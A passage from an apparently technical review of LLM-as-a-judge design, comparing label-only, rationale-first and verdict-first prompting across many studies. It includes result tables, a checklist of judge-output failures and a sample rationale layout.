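The small gains for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash may mean that strong models no longer need to write out long reasoning to judge well. Many recent models let the user set how much they reason, and the evidence from these settings is mixed.

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had AI judges grade 200 proofs of olympiad problems, with a correct proof for reference, and compared their pass-or-fail decisions with those of human experts. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed with the experts 71.5% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them on 84% of the proofs at both its default setting and high effort, although high effort cost four times as much. The agreement of GPT-OSS-120B, a much cheaper open model, depended heavily on the effort setting, and at the highest it averaged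 85% over four runs, about the same as Gemini.

The reference proof may have reduced the judge's need for extra reasoning. Grayzel points to a similar study without reference proofs, in which cheap judges were about 10% less accurate than the strongest ones. With a reference, that gap disappeared.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that reasoning effort made almost no difference when judges, including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, classified accuracy. They were right 96.5% of the time at default effort and 96.4% at low effort, and on the ambiguous cases 64.2% and 64.5%. Neither this study nor Grayzel's comparison of Gemini settings turned reasoning off, so they show only that some reasoning can work as well as more.

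OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models do show large gains from reasoning, though on a task that is not pairwise. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three of these models recordings of AI agents operating a computer, often over hundreds of steps. For each step, the models judged which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. The table compares their answers to the last three questions with human labels. Scores are macro-F1, which weights "yes" and "no" equally even if one is rare, and 100 is perfect. Each arrow runs from the score with no reasoning to the score at maximum effort.

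| Judge | Completed? | Progress? | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (largest) | 67.8 → 94.3 | 69.5 → 74.7 | 67.5 → 61.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.8 → 94.8 | 67.6 → 69.2 | 65.2 → 62.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | 81.2 → 93.3 | 53.6 → 52.8 | 58.9 → 58.9 |
| Second human | 97.6 | 94.1 | 91.6 |

Reasoning brought all three judges close to human performance on completion, which a judge can often check against the screenshots. Sol gained more than 26 points, so even a strong model can benefit greatly from reasoning when it has a long record to check. But averaged over all four decisions, Terra did worse at low, medium and high effort than with no reasoning, and did better only at the two highest settings. Wang and colleagues suggest that a tight limit may cut the model's explicit reasoning short.

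More reasoning made Sol and Terra worse at judging feasibility. Human annotators marked 15.3% of steps as aimed at an infeasible subgoal. Sol marked 9.7% without reasoning and only 5.1% at maximum effort, so the extra reasoning made it more likely to judge a subgoal feasible. Wang and colleagues think feasibility is partly a matter of opinion, because a menu option that seems not to exist may be hidden in a submenu. The human annotators also agreed with each other less on feasibility than on completion.

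## Comparisons in which a rationale lowers agreement

A rationale is most useful when a comparison requires reasoning. Many comparisons require little, because the better response is the one that does what the user asked. In several experiments, judges chose that response less often when they first wrote about both responses.

### Responses that only look better

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a test set of 419 pairs in which only one response follows the instruction. In one pair, the user asks for the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The correct response is "96", while the other explains over two sentences that a cube with side s has an area of 6s² but never gives the number.

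LLMBar's adversarial set contains 319 pairs like this, in which the wrong response is designed to be attractive. For 134 of them, the researchers searched a dataset for a second, similar instruction and used a good answer to it as the wrong response to the first. The right response usually came from a weaker model, so it tends to look less polished. The researchers discarded pairs that ChatGPT judges mostly got right and checked the rest by hand. LLMBar's other 100 pairs, the natural set, come from existing preference data, after removing pairs where the choice was a matter of taste. Two researchers independently labeled each comparison in a sample of 80, and they agreed on 94%.

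The label-only prompt forbids any explanation. The rationale-first prompt calls for a brief one and instructs the judge not to name a winner at the start, which should prevent the early verdicts seen in the rationales about the kitten summaries. Under both prompts, the judge must put instruction following ahead of qualities such as helpfulness and detail, and a response should not contain more or less than the user asked for.

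With these rules, GPT-4 chose the right response 83.7% of the time when it gave only a label and 80.2% when it wrote a rationale first. On the adversarial pairs, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.6%. These averages give equal weight to the natural set and the four parts of the adversarial set, and accuracy fell in all five. With a rationale, GPT-4 got about 27 more judgments wrong out of 838, counting both orders of each pair. If the rationale changed 100 judgments, chance would typically shift the total by 10 to 14, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The rules made a bigger difference than the rationale, since label-only accuracy was 77.2% without them.

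Zeng and colleagues ran the same two prompts on five other judges. In the table, each arrow points from the label-only result to the rationale-first result, and all figures are percentages of pairs or judgments.

| Judge | Right response | Same verdict in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.7 → 80.2 | 91.8 → 88.3 | 12 → 14 |
| PaLM 2 | 68.8 → 58.7 | 73.7 → 44.4 | 18 → 14 |
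| Falcon-180B | 55.9 → 51.7 | 41.0 → 12.0 | 15 → 4 |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | 49.2 → 45.5 | 56.1 → 51.7 | 29 → 30 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 45.8 → 46.3 | 73.4 → 53.8 | 41 → 31 |
| ChatGPT, June 2023 | 40.8 → 41.3 | 63.3 → 55.2 | 41 → 36 |

The last column follows from the other two. The judge has to pick a winner, so a pair on which its verdict flips counts once as right and once as wrong. If a is the share of right judgments and g the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders, then

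$$\text{wrong in both orders} = \frac{1+g}{2} - a$$

Adding a rationale made all six judges less consistent. PaLM 2 reversed its choice on more than half of the pairs, and Falcon on 88%.

The half-point gains of LLaMA-2 and the June version of ChatGPT on the adversarial pairs do not mean that the rationale helped them, because both judges scored below 50%. A judge whose verdict depends only on position scores exactly 50%, so verdicts that flip more often with position will raise a score that starts below that. On the natural pairs, where every judge started well above 50%, all six lost accuracy, from one point for GPT-4 to 17 for Falcon.

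The rationale prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 63.9% to 84.3% on a separate set of two-digit addition problems, consistent with the results on mathematics. But it lowered accuracy from 46.6% to 40.4% on instructions that put a rule about wording above everything else, including the quality of the response.

### Twenty-five judges and four test sets

Six models from 2023 are a narrow basis for a general claim. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 open models with 15 judging procedures on the two LLMBar sets, 200 MT-Bench comparisons and 411 pairs of summaries written to a specific request. It kept only summary pairs on which all the human annotators agreed. The label-only and rationale-first prompts came from LLMBar. The table shows average agreement with the human labels across the 25 models for six of the procedures.

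| What the judge writes before its verdict | LLMBar natural | LLMBar adversarial | MT-Bench | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.7% | 53.5% | 70.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| A rationale | 73.6% | 53.6% | 70.2% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| A comparison on each of several qualities, in separate calls | 77.1% | 42.3% | 72.5% | 62.3% | 63.6% |
| Questions to check, specific to the instruction | 75.8% | 56.2% | 70.7% | 65.7% | 67.1% |
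| Its own response to the instruction | 76.2% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 65.2% | 67.1% |
| An analysis of each response by itself | 76.4% | 61.8% | 69.7% | 63.8% | 67.9% |

A rationale lowered average agreement by 0.6 points, a statistically significant loss but much smaller than GPT-4's on LLMBar. The loss was significant on the natural pairs and the summaries, while the adversarial average did not change. Many of the 25 models score below 50% on the adversarial pairs, so extra flips may have hidden some of the loss there. The models flipped more often overall, and their consistency between orders fell from 46.0 to 41.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

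The strongest models seem to lose little or no agreement when they give a rationale first. Liu and colleagues took the best result from any model on each test set, and these results averaged 84.8% for label-only and 85.2% for rationale-first.

They also gave GPT-4o the prompts from three popular chatbot benchmarks, which are more elaborate than the label-only prompt. The Arena-Hard prompt, for instance, has the judge write its own answer, correct mistakes in the responses, and then consider helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and creativity.

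| Prompt for GPT-4o | Average | MT-Bench | Summaries | LLMBar adversarial | LLMBar natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 85.7% | 79.8% | 81.3% | 84.5% | 97.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 83.2% | 75.4% | 78.8% | 94.5% |
| WildBench | 82.2% | 84.0% | 73.7% | 75.5% | 95.5% |
| AlpacaEval | 81.1% | 83.7% | 76.5% | 70.2% | 94.0% |

All three prompts did worse than the direct verdict overall but better on MT-Bench. Each MT-Bench gain was only seven or eight comparisons out of 200, so any one of them could be due to chance. The prompts also differ in their criteria, so the gains can't be attributed to rationales alone.

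Those criteria may explain the reversal. The label-only prompt includes LLMBar's rule against giving more than the user asked for, and the LLMBar researchers applied the same standard when labeling. MT-Bench voters were free to reward extra detail. A longer evaluation that credits such detail would then move GPT-4o's verdicts towards the MT-Bench votes and away from the LLMBar labels.

### What happens when judges stop explaining

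A later experiment seems to contradict the finding that rationales make judges less consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 650 questions with six answers each and had 13 judges compare every pair of answers in both orders. The easy pairs came from six models of very different ability, and the hard pairs from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first run, the judges explained each verdict, using a prompt much like Zheng and colleagues' default. In the second, they gave only the verdict.

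Without explanations, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy pairs and 7 on the hard pairs. The table shows the share of pairs on which six of the judges contradicted themselves after a swap, so lower is better. Each arrow goes from verdicts with explanations to verdicts without them.

| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% → 8.2% | 25.0% → 24.4% |
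| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% → 15.2% | 43.6% → 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% → 12.9% | 46.7% → 34.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% → 15.2% | 50.2% → 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% → 18.0% | 41.3% → 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% → 36.4% | 57.3% → 62.5% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation on hard pairs, while top models manage without it or even improve. This fits Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3 well but is not a reliable rule, since GPT-4o mini, one of the weaker judges, improved without explanations and the small Qwen3-4B hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so it may still reason internally when the prompt removes its visible explanation.

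Several differences could explain why LLMBar gave the opposite result. These judges are about two years newer, they could declare a tie, and they compared ordinary answers instead of pairs designed to mislead.

A judge can be consistent and still have low agreement. One that always picked the longer response would never contradict itself, but it would get the cube question wrong every time. LLMBar reports that SteamSHP, a small model trained to predict human preferences, gave the same verdict in both orders for 89.7% of the pairs but chose the right response only 37.6% of the time.

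Across the 13 judges, the more consistent ones made fewer errors on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But this compares different models, and a good model is likely to be both consistent and accurate, so a prompt that makes one judge more consistent does not necessarily make it agree more with people. People also disagree with each other on these questions. When Feng and colleagues had different graduate students judge the two orders, the verdicts conflicted on 33% of the hard pairs.

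### Why a rationale can mislead a judge

Zeng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's rationales were often more biased towards the response with better superficial quality. This is plausible for the cube question, since an explanation of the formula offers more to praise than "96". It also fits the drop on instructions with a wording rule, where the response that broke the rule was usually better written.

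Surface appeal, however, does not fully explain the lower agreement. If it did, judges would pick the polished response in both orders more often, and the share of pairs wrong in both orders (the last column of the LLMBar table) would rise. For GPT-4, that share rose by only two points, while the share of pairs on which its verdict flipped rose by more than three. For PaLM 2, Falcon and LLaMA-2, the share wrong in both orders fell, and rationales instead made their verdicts depend more on position.

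There is better evidence that irrelevant criteria lower agreement. In the tests on 25 models, comparing the responses on several general qualities improved judges' agreement on MT-Bench and the natural pairs. On the adversarial pairs, this cut agreement from 53.5% to 42.3%, well below chance. A response to the wrong instruction can still win on clarity, detail and accuracy. When the judge instead wrote questions specific to the instruction, agreement on the adversarial pairs rose to 56.2%. For the cube, a useful question would be whether the response gives the surface area for side length 4.

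A rationale may also introduce different criteria each time. Feng and colleagues tested this by having judges write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question. Contradictions between the two answer orders fell by 16%, so at least some of the inconsistency comes from judges changing their criteria depending on the answers they are comparing. However, fixed criteria do not guarantee agreement. Kimi-K2.5 was less accurate on legal questions when it used its own generic scoring guides.

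An early mistake in a rationale can distort the rest of it, because the judge builds on what it has already written. This can happen even without an arithmetic error. If the first sentence happens to favor the response shown first, the judge is likely to defend that choice in the rest of the rationale, and if the order is swapped, it may defend the other response just as readily. This would produce the flips seen in LLMBar.

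The results of analyzing each response separately fit this account. The judge writes each analysis without seeing the other response, so neither analysis can depend on the order of the responses. This procedure had the highest average agreement of the 15, and its consistency score was 55.0, compared with 41.7 for an ordinary rationale. But it lowered agreement on the summaries, and it ranked seventh when Liu and colleagues compared the best results for each procedure.

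Another example is addition in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 chose the right response 21.3% of the time without a rationale and 22.2% with one. It reached 93.5% when, before seeing either response, it wrote its own answer and a few questions to check. GPT-4 could evidently do the task, but writing a rationale with both responses in view barely raised its accuracy. It failed similarly on MT-Bench mathematics, where it copied a chatbot's mistake in a problem it could solve alone.

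These experiments suggest that writing more is a risk for a judge whose reasoning is unreliable. They don't isolate the effect of the first mistake, because none of them changed an early sentence to see how the verdict responded. *Think-J* (2025) compares label-only and rationale-first prompts on RewardBench for two base models. One model scored 77.4% with the label-only prompt and 77.5% with the rationale-first prompt. The other fell from 68.8% to 58.8% when it wrote a rationale first. Its largest loss was on safety, from 76.5% to 50.8%, but it also lost almost five points on reasoning questions, where a rationale should help most.

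Some losses in agreement depend less on the rationale's content. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) links lower accuracy in pointwise scoring with rationales to narrower judgment distributions, although rationales mostly helped in its pairwise tests.

### Preferences that are hard to put into words

People can often tell which of two stories they like better without being able to say why. If the reasons they would give are not the real ones, a judge that reasons in words might make a defensible choice that few readers share. This could matter for creative writing, but it cannot explain the losses on LLMBar, where the right response is nearly always clear to an expert.

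*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write to a prompt. The preferred story in each pair has clearly more upvotes despite being online for less time. The researchers also balanced the pairs so that length did not predict the winner. They trained two kinds of judge on 43,827 older pairs, one to answer with a single letter and the other to write a rationale before choosing. The single-letter judge agreed with the upvote-based preference on about 78% of test pairs and the rationale-first judge on 72%, a difference of roughly 150 pairs.

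Fein and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning adds noise to judgments of story quality. Judges were more often correct when their rationales discussed the plot, but most other features of the rationales had hardly any relation to accuracy.

The loss may also come partly from the training data. The rationale-first judge learned from rationales written by GPT-4.1, and even the best judge not trained on these stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with Reddit's voters only 73% of the time. Learning to reason like GPT-4.1 may therefore have limited the trained judge. The rationale-first judge's accuracy also improved with model size, while the single-letter judge's stayed flat, so part of the gap may arise because small models struggle to write good rationales.

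By contrast, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports higher agreement for a model that gives a rationale. Its test set contains 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, without factual errors or large differences in length. Trained annotators scored each text for creativity, style and emotional effect. On the English pairs, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning, chose the preferred text 81.8% of the time. Reward models that only output a score averaged 52.7% across both languages, close to chance.

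The paper concludes that judging subjective quality may require intermediate reasoning, but its results are less clear. Two other reward models from the same reasoning family scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, while one score-only model reached 62.6%. The models also differ in their training, so the 81.8% score cannot be attributed to the written reasoning. That score does show that a judge can write out its reasoning and still predict literary taste well.

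In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), score-only models mostly led overall, but judges that generate text did better on the reasoning tasks. This comparison has a similar limitation because it is between types of model, not output formats.

Reasoning made no visible difference when models without special training judged literary writing. The 14 general-purpose models in *Beyond Correctness* averaged 53.9% agreement, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than the others.

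## Explanation before or after the verdict

Most of the comparisons so far were between a judge that explained its verdict beforehand and one that gave no explanation. A verdict-first judge gives its verdict and then explains it, which makes the label easy to find and still lets readers see the reasons.

### What each order allows

Because a language model writes from left to right, an explanation can affect the verdict only if it comes first. Write x for the prompt with both responses, v for the verdict and c for the explanation. The two orders produce the output in different steps:

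$$\text{verdict-first:}\quad P(v, c \mid x) = P(v \mid x)\; P(c \mid x, v)$$

$$\text{rationale-first:}\quad P(c, v \mid x) = P(c \mid x)\; P(v \mid x, c)$$

When the verdict comes before the explanation, it depends only on the prompt, so a developer could stop the output right after the verdict and get the same label. The verdict can also depend on the explanation if the explanation comes first, and a later section looks at whether it does.

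Verdict-first and label-only prompts can also produce different verdicts because only the verdict-first prompt asks for an explanation, even though the judge writes nothing before its verdict in either case.

### ChatGPT's scores in both orders

That difference was large in Chiang and Lee's *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023). They had ChatGPT score texts one at a time, 20 times for each quality, and averaged the scores. The first set of texts was SummEval, which contains 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles, with human ratings from 1 to 5. The prompts differed only in how they asked for the answer. The table shows the Pearson correlation between ChatGPT's scores and the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship.

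| What the prompt asks for | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| An answer in any form | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

Prompts that asked for an explanation, whether before or after the score, did better than the score-only prompt on all four qualities. The analysis-first prompt did better than the score-first prompt on coherence but worse on relevance. Both results held when Chiang and Lee lowered the sampling temperature, which makes the output less random. The result for consistency changed, with the score-first prompt ahead at the two lower temperatures.

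The researchers also calculated Kendall's τ, which is closer to a preference label because it measures whether ChatGPT and the human raters put summaries of the same article in the same order. On coherence, τ was 0.248 for the bare score, 0.440 for score-first and 0.476 for analysis-first. If there were no ties, ChatGPT and the raters would have agreed on the order of 62%, 72% and 74% of pairs. Score-first and analysis-first were nearly equal on consistency and fluency, and score-first led on relevance by 0.348 to 0.305. Asking for an explanation therefore made much more difference than whether it came before or after the score.

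The second set was Topical-Chat, with six possible replies to each of 60 conversations. Here the correlations were calculated within each conversation and then averaged.

| What the prompt asks for | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.431 | 0.507 | 0.631 | 0.666 |
| An answer in any form | 0.572 | 0.523 | 0.676 | 0.747 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.610 | 0.771 |
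| Analysis, then score | 0.573 | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.725 |

Each order has the higher correlation twice. Analysis-first looks better in the paper's main table for Topical-Chat, which gives correlations calculated across all 360 replies. But the analysis-first row there is identical to the one in the table above, which can't be right, because the two tables calculate the correlations differently. The row probably belongs in the table above, because its groundedness figure of 0.725 is close to the others there and far above those in the main table.

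Chiang and Lee found no significant difference between asking for the explanation before the score and asking for it after, and they advise always asking for one. The advice is sound for the summaries but weaker for Topical-Chat, where both orders did slightly worse on coherence and engagingness than asking for the score alone.

The researchers guess that asking for an explanation helps even when ChatGPT writes it after the score, because a model that has to explain its score tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and such a score is more likely to match a human's. Their results suggest a simpler cause for part of the gain. When the prompt asked a plain question and left the form of the answer open, ChatGPT still mostly replied with a single number, yet the correlation for consistency rose from 0.328 to 0.476. Asking for an explanation did not raise it further. The instruction to give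 "scores ONLY" may therefore have been harmful, at least to this model. On coherence and relevance, asking for an explanation did bring a further gain. The researchers' guess could explain that gain, but nobody has tested the guess directly.

### G-Eval's evaluation steps are instructions

The score-only prompt came from G-Eval, a widely used scoring method with a feature called "auto chain-ofthought". Before any scoring, a language model reads the task description and criteria and writes a list of evaluation steps. For coherence, the steps are to find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary presents them clearly and logically, and assign a score from 1 to 5. The same list goes into the prompt for every summary, and the judge replies with a number. Despite the feature's name, the list is not a rationale, because the model writes it without seeing any summary and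 so cannot point out a particular summary's mistakes.

G-Eval's evaluation steps had mixed effects in Chiang and Lee's tests. With score-only output, the steps raised the correlation on SummEval for coherence (from 0.344 to 0.450), consistency and relevance, but lowered it for fluency. On Topical-Chat, they made no significant difference for three qualities and clearly lowered the correlation for the fourth, groundedness. Chiang and Lee were not surprised, since the steps often only paraphrase the criteria. G-Eval is therefore better classed as a label-only method with longer instructions, even though it is described as using chain-of-thought.

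G-Eval's published prompt for fluency also mistakenly asked for a score from 1 to 3, while the human raters had used a scale of 1 to 5 and quite different criteria. This mismatch significantly lowered the correlation with human ratings when ChatGPT analyzed the summary before scoring it. Chiang and Lee think that writing an analysis makes ChatGPT stick more closely to the criteria in the prompt, which is a drawback when the criteria are wrong.

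### Other direct tests of the order

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, compared the two orders on preference labels. For each of 80 questions, a judge, either GPT-4 or ChatGPT, scored an answer from ChatGPT and one from the chatbot Vicuna-13B side by side. One prompt asked for the two scores on the first line and an explanation below, and the other asked for the explanation first. Three of the researchers voted on which answer was better or whether they tied. Explaining first raised GPT-4's agreement with the majority vote from 52.7% to 56.5%, and ChatGPT's from 44.4% to 52.6%. The individual voters matched the majority 72% of the time.

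These gains amount to about three extra matches for GPT-4 and seven for ChatGPT. If the new prompt changed 20 verdicts, chance would typically shift the total by four or five, so GPT-4's gain could easily be luck and ChatGPT's is only suggestive. ChatGPT also became far more consistent, with its verdict changing on 35% of pairs when the answers were swapped, down from 82.5%. But Wang and colleagues also averaged three outputs per comparison in that test, so putting the explanation first may not account for all of the improvement.

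A cleaner test changed only the order of two fields in the output. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, collected 25 sets of AI-written dialogues with faults such as repetition and contradiction, and asked four OpenAI models to rate the severity from 1 to 10 and give reasons. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 3.26 with "score" before "reasons" and 5.34 with "reasons" first, although the reasons themselves were similar. The model evidently identified much the same faults either way, but its score fully reflected them only when the reasons came first.

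The effect varied with the model and the prompt. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 gave nearly the same average in both orders, 7.69 and 7.54. The prompt also contained five special rules, one of which prioritized the number of problems over their impact. When Chen and colleagues removed the rules, the differences between the formats shrank. This fits the idea that a judge applies the prompt's criteria more strictly if it writes its reasons first. The experiment had no human scores, so it does not show which order is more accurate. Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024) report the same effect in *A Better LLM Evaluator for Text Generation*, but the two papers share much of their text and should count as one result.

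With newer judges, the order has mattered less. *HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) automatically searched over eight features of a scoring prompt, including whether the judge explains before the score, after it or not at all. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, scored summaries, dialogue replies, stories, and descriptions of hotels and restaurants. The table shows, in hundredths, how much each option raised or lowered the correlation with human ratings relative to the average option.

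| Explanation | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Before the score | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| After the score | 0.0 | −0.3 |

The largest gap is about 0.01, while the effects typically varied by 0.01 to 0.02 across tasks and qualities. The better order also differs between the two judges. Other features mattered far more. For instance, a scale of 1 to 3 lowered both judges' performance by about 0.035 compared with the average scale. In a separate test on Topical-Chat, Wen and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o-mini for an explanation made a negligible difference, contrary to what Chiang and Lee had found with ChatGPT. Wen and colleagues used a newer model and took a single output per text instead of averaging 20.

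*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) favors putting the verdict first. It uses the open model OLMo2-32B to rate hundreds of thousands of text continuations from 0 to 2. The researchers started from an existing prompt that asked for an explanation before the score. When they moved the score to the front, agreement with human annotations rose, though they do not say by how much. They also needed only 10 tokens per judgment instead of about 150, because nothing generated after the score could change it.

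There is no general reason to prefer either order when judging matters of taste or writing quality. Comparisons with a checkable answer are different, because a judge that gives its verdict first has nowhere to write out its calculation before deciding. None of these experiments tests the order on such comparisons alone, but GPT-4's mistake with the shopper's books, where it changed its sum to fit its verdict, shows the danger of judging first.

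### When the output does not follow the intended order

A judge prompted to give its rationale first can still begin with its verdict. Lee and colleagues' judge, for example, opened its rationale with "Summary 2 is better". The prompt's wording encourages this, because a direct response to "explain which one is better", followed by "Rationale:", starts by naming the better summary.

The judge may then make the rest of the rationale fit the opening. When the researchers made the judge's output more random, the judge began its rationale for the kitten post by calling Summary 2 more coherent and accurate. It then praised Summary 2 for including the Giardia diagnosis, which appears only in Summary 1.

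Two of Lee and colleagues' other prompts delay the verdict. The one for helpfulness asks the judge to discuss each response, then explain which is better, and finally select one. The summary prompt with a worked example ends in "Thoughts on Summary 1 -", so the judge has to start with the first summary instead of a comparison. Whether the delay itself improves agreement is unclear, because these prompts also differ from the first one in other ways.

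The output format can also reverse the order. A prompt in *BoRP* (2026) tells the judge to formulate a rationale and then assign a score "based on that rationale", but the required format puts the score first, and the examples begin with a number. The paper correctly labels this prompt "Score-then-Reason", but someone who read only the steps would take it for rationale-first. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), the prompt for a "Rating-first" method asks for a score and an explanation, and only the order of those words suggests which comes first. If a format has named fields and software sorts them alphabetically, "label" will come before "rationale" whatever order the developer wrote them in.

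When reasoning mode is on, the model reasons before it writes its visible answer, even if that answer begins with the verdict, as in "1, because...". Comparing verdict-first and explanation-first answers from such a model therefore reveals little about the value of reasoning first.

Switching the mode off does not always stop the reasoning either. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on ordinary questions. Another model judged whether the visible text of each output contained at least one step of reasoning, and its judgments matched those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time. The table shows how often the models reasoned visibly with the mode off (or at its minimum for Gemini), first with no further instruction and then when told to give the answer "directly without any reasoning".

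| Type of question | Mode off | Mode off and told not to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open answer | 99.7% | 62% |

Lei and colleagues did not test judging tasks, but choosing between "1" and "2" is most like answering a multiple-choice question. This suggests that an instruction not to reason would usually work and that the switch alone often would not. The subject of the question also matters. When the researchers turned numerical multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no questions, Qwen3-32B still reasoned visibly in 37% of its answers. A judge choosing between two solutions to a mathematics problem might do the same. The supposedly label-only judge would then produce some rationales, and the measured benefit of asking for rationales would be too small.

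Models also differed widely. With the mode off, Qwen3-32B gave only the answer to 95.5% of humanities questions in a multiple-choice test, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 1.7%. These figures cover only visible text, so they don't rule out reasoning that a provider hides.

A stricter method is to write the start of the model's answer for it, so that it has to give the answer next. For the three Qwen models and DeepSeek, this lowered accuracy by 9 points on yes-or-no questions, 18 on multiple choice and 51 on open questions, compared with switching reasoning mode off. After answering, some outputs continued with reasoning and a different answer. If a judge did this, its output would contain two verdicts, and the recorded label would depend on which one the software extracted.

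### Checks and a sample layout

Each of these failures is visible in the raw output or the model's settings. Reading about 50 outputs before a large labeling run should be enough to find the common ones.

| Failure | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rationale opens with a winner | Count the rationales whose first sentence names the better response | Ask for notes on each response before any comparison |
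| The format puts the verdict first | Look at the output before any software has processed it | Put the verdict last in the format and in every example |
| The judge reasons before a label-only or verdict-first answer | Look for text before the verdict and for reasoning tokens in the usage record | Switch reasoning mode off and tell the judge to answer without reasoning |
| The output contains two verdicts | Count the outputs whose first and last verdicts differ | Accept a verdict only from one marked line, and rerun outputs that have two |

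A rationale-first layout can make an early verdict less likely by giving the judge something else to write first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, uses a simple version with a "Reasoning:" line above the "Verdict:" line, but the judge can still start its reasoning by naming the winner. The version below, filled in for the kitten summaries, divides the reasoning into separate notes.

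```
Task: Summarize the problem and what the writer wants to know.
Summary 1: Includes the disclaimer and the question about the fee.
  Names Giardia, which is not in the post.
Summary 2: Accurate, but leaves out the disclaimer and does not
  mention the adoption fee.
Main difference: Summary 1 covers more but adds a detail.
  The missing fee matters more to the writer's question.
Verdict: 1
```

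The line about the task comes first so that the judge has a standard before it discusses either summary. For a question with a checkable answer, that line should contain the judge's own solution, preferably from a separate call without the responses. The notes on the two responses still appear in a fixed order, so each pair needs a second run with the responses swapped. The output limit also has to leave room for the last line, which contains the label.

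## Reading a label from the judge's probabilities

A judge that ends its output with "Verdict: 1" has also computed a probability for "2". The person collecting labels can store only the verdict or use the probabilities. This choice matters more when the judge writes a rationale first, because the rationale can change the probabilities a great deal without changing the verdict.

### The most probable verdict and the mean

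Suppose a judge scores two responses separately and assigns these probabilities to the possible scores:

| | 6 | 7 | 8 | Most probable score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Response B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 7 | 6.75 |

The responses tie at 7 if each gets its most probable score. The mean instead weights each score by its probability, which gives Response A 0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.3. Response A now wins because an 8 was almost as probable as a 7 for Response A, while a 6 was almost as probable as a 7 for Response B. According to *TrustJudge* (2025), the information lost by keeping only the most probable score is a main reason judges' scores conflict with their direct comparisons.

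A judge that chooses between "1" and "2" has no scores in between, so both methods give the same winner within a single run, but they can differ once the two response orders are combined. In the earlier example, Summary 1 had a probability of 0.75 in one order and 0.45 in the other. The most probable verdicts conflict and give a tie, while the mean of 0.60 favors Summary 1.

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two methods in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Their judges were GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the specialized evaluator Prometheus-2-7B). The judges scored the responses from 1 to 9 in separate prompts, scored both in one prompt, or named the winner. The tests were RewardBench and 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons on which the human raters were unanimous. A tie earned half a point. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120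 cases. Each case was one judge using one format, with or without a rationale, on MT-Bench or one of RewardBench's four parts.

Most of the improvement from 72.2% to 79.3% came from ties. When Llama scored RewardBench responses separately and without rationales, its most probable scores tied on 35% of pairs. The mean chose the right response in 69% of those pairs, whereas a tie earns 50% credit. That adds 0.35 × 19, or about 6.7 of the 7.1 points. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

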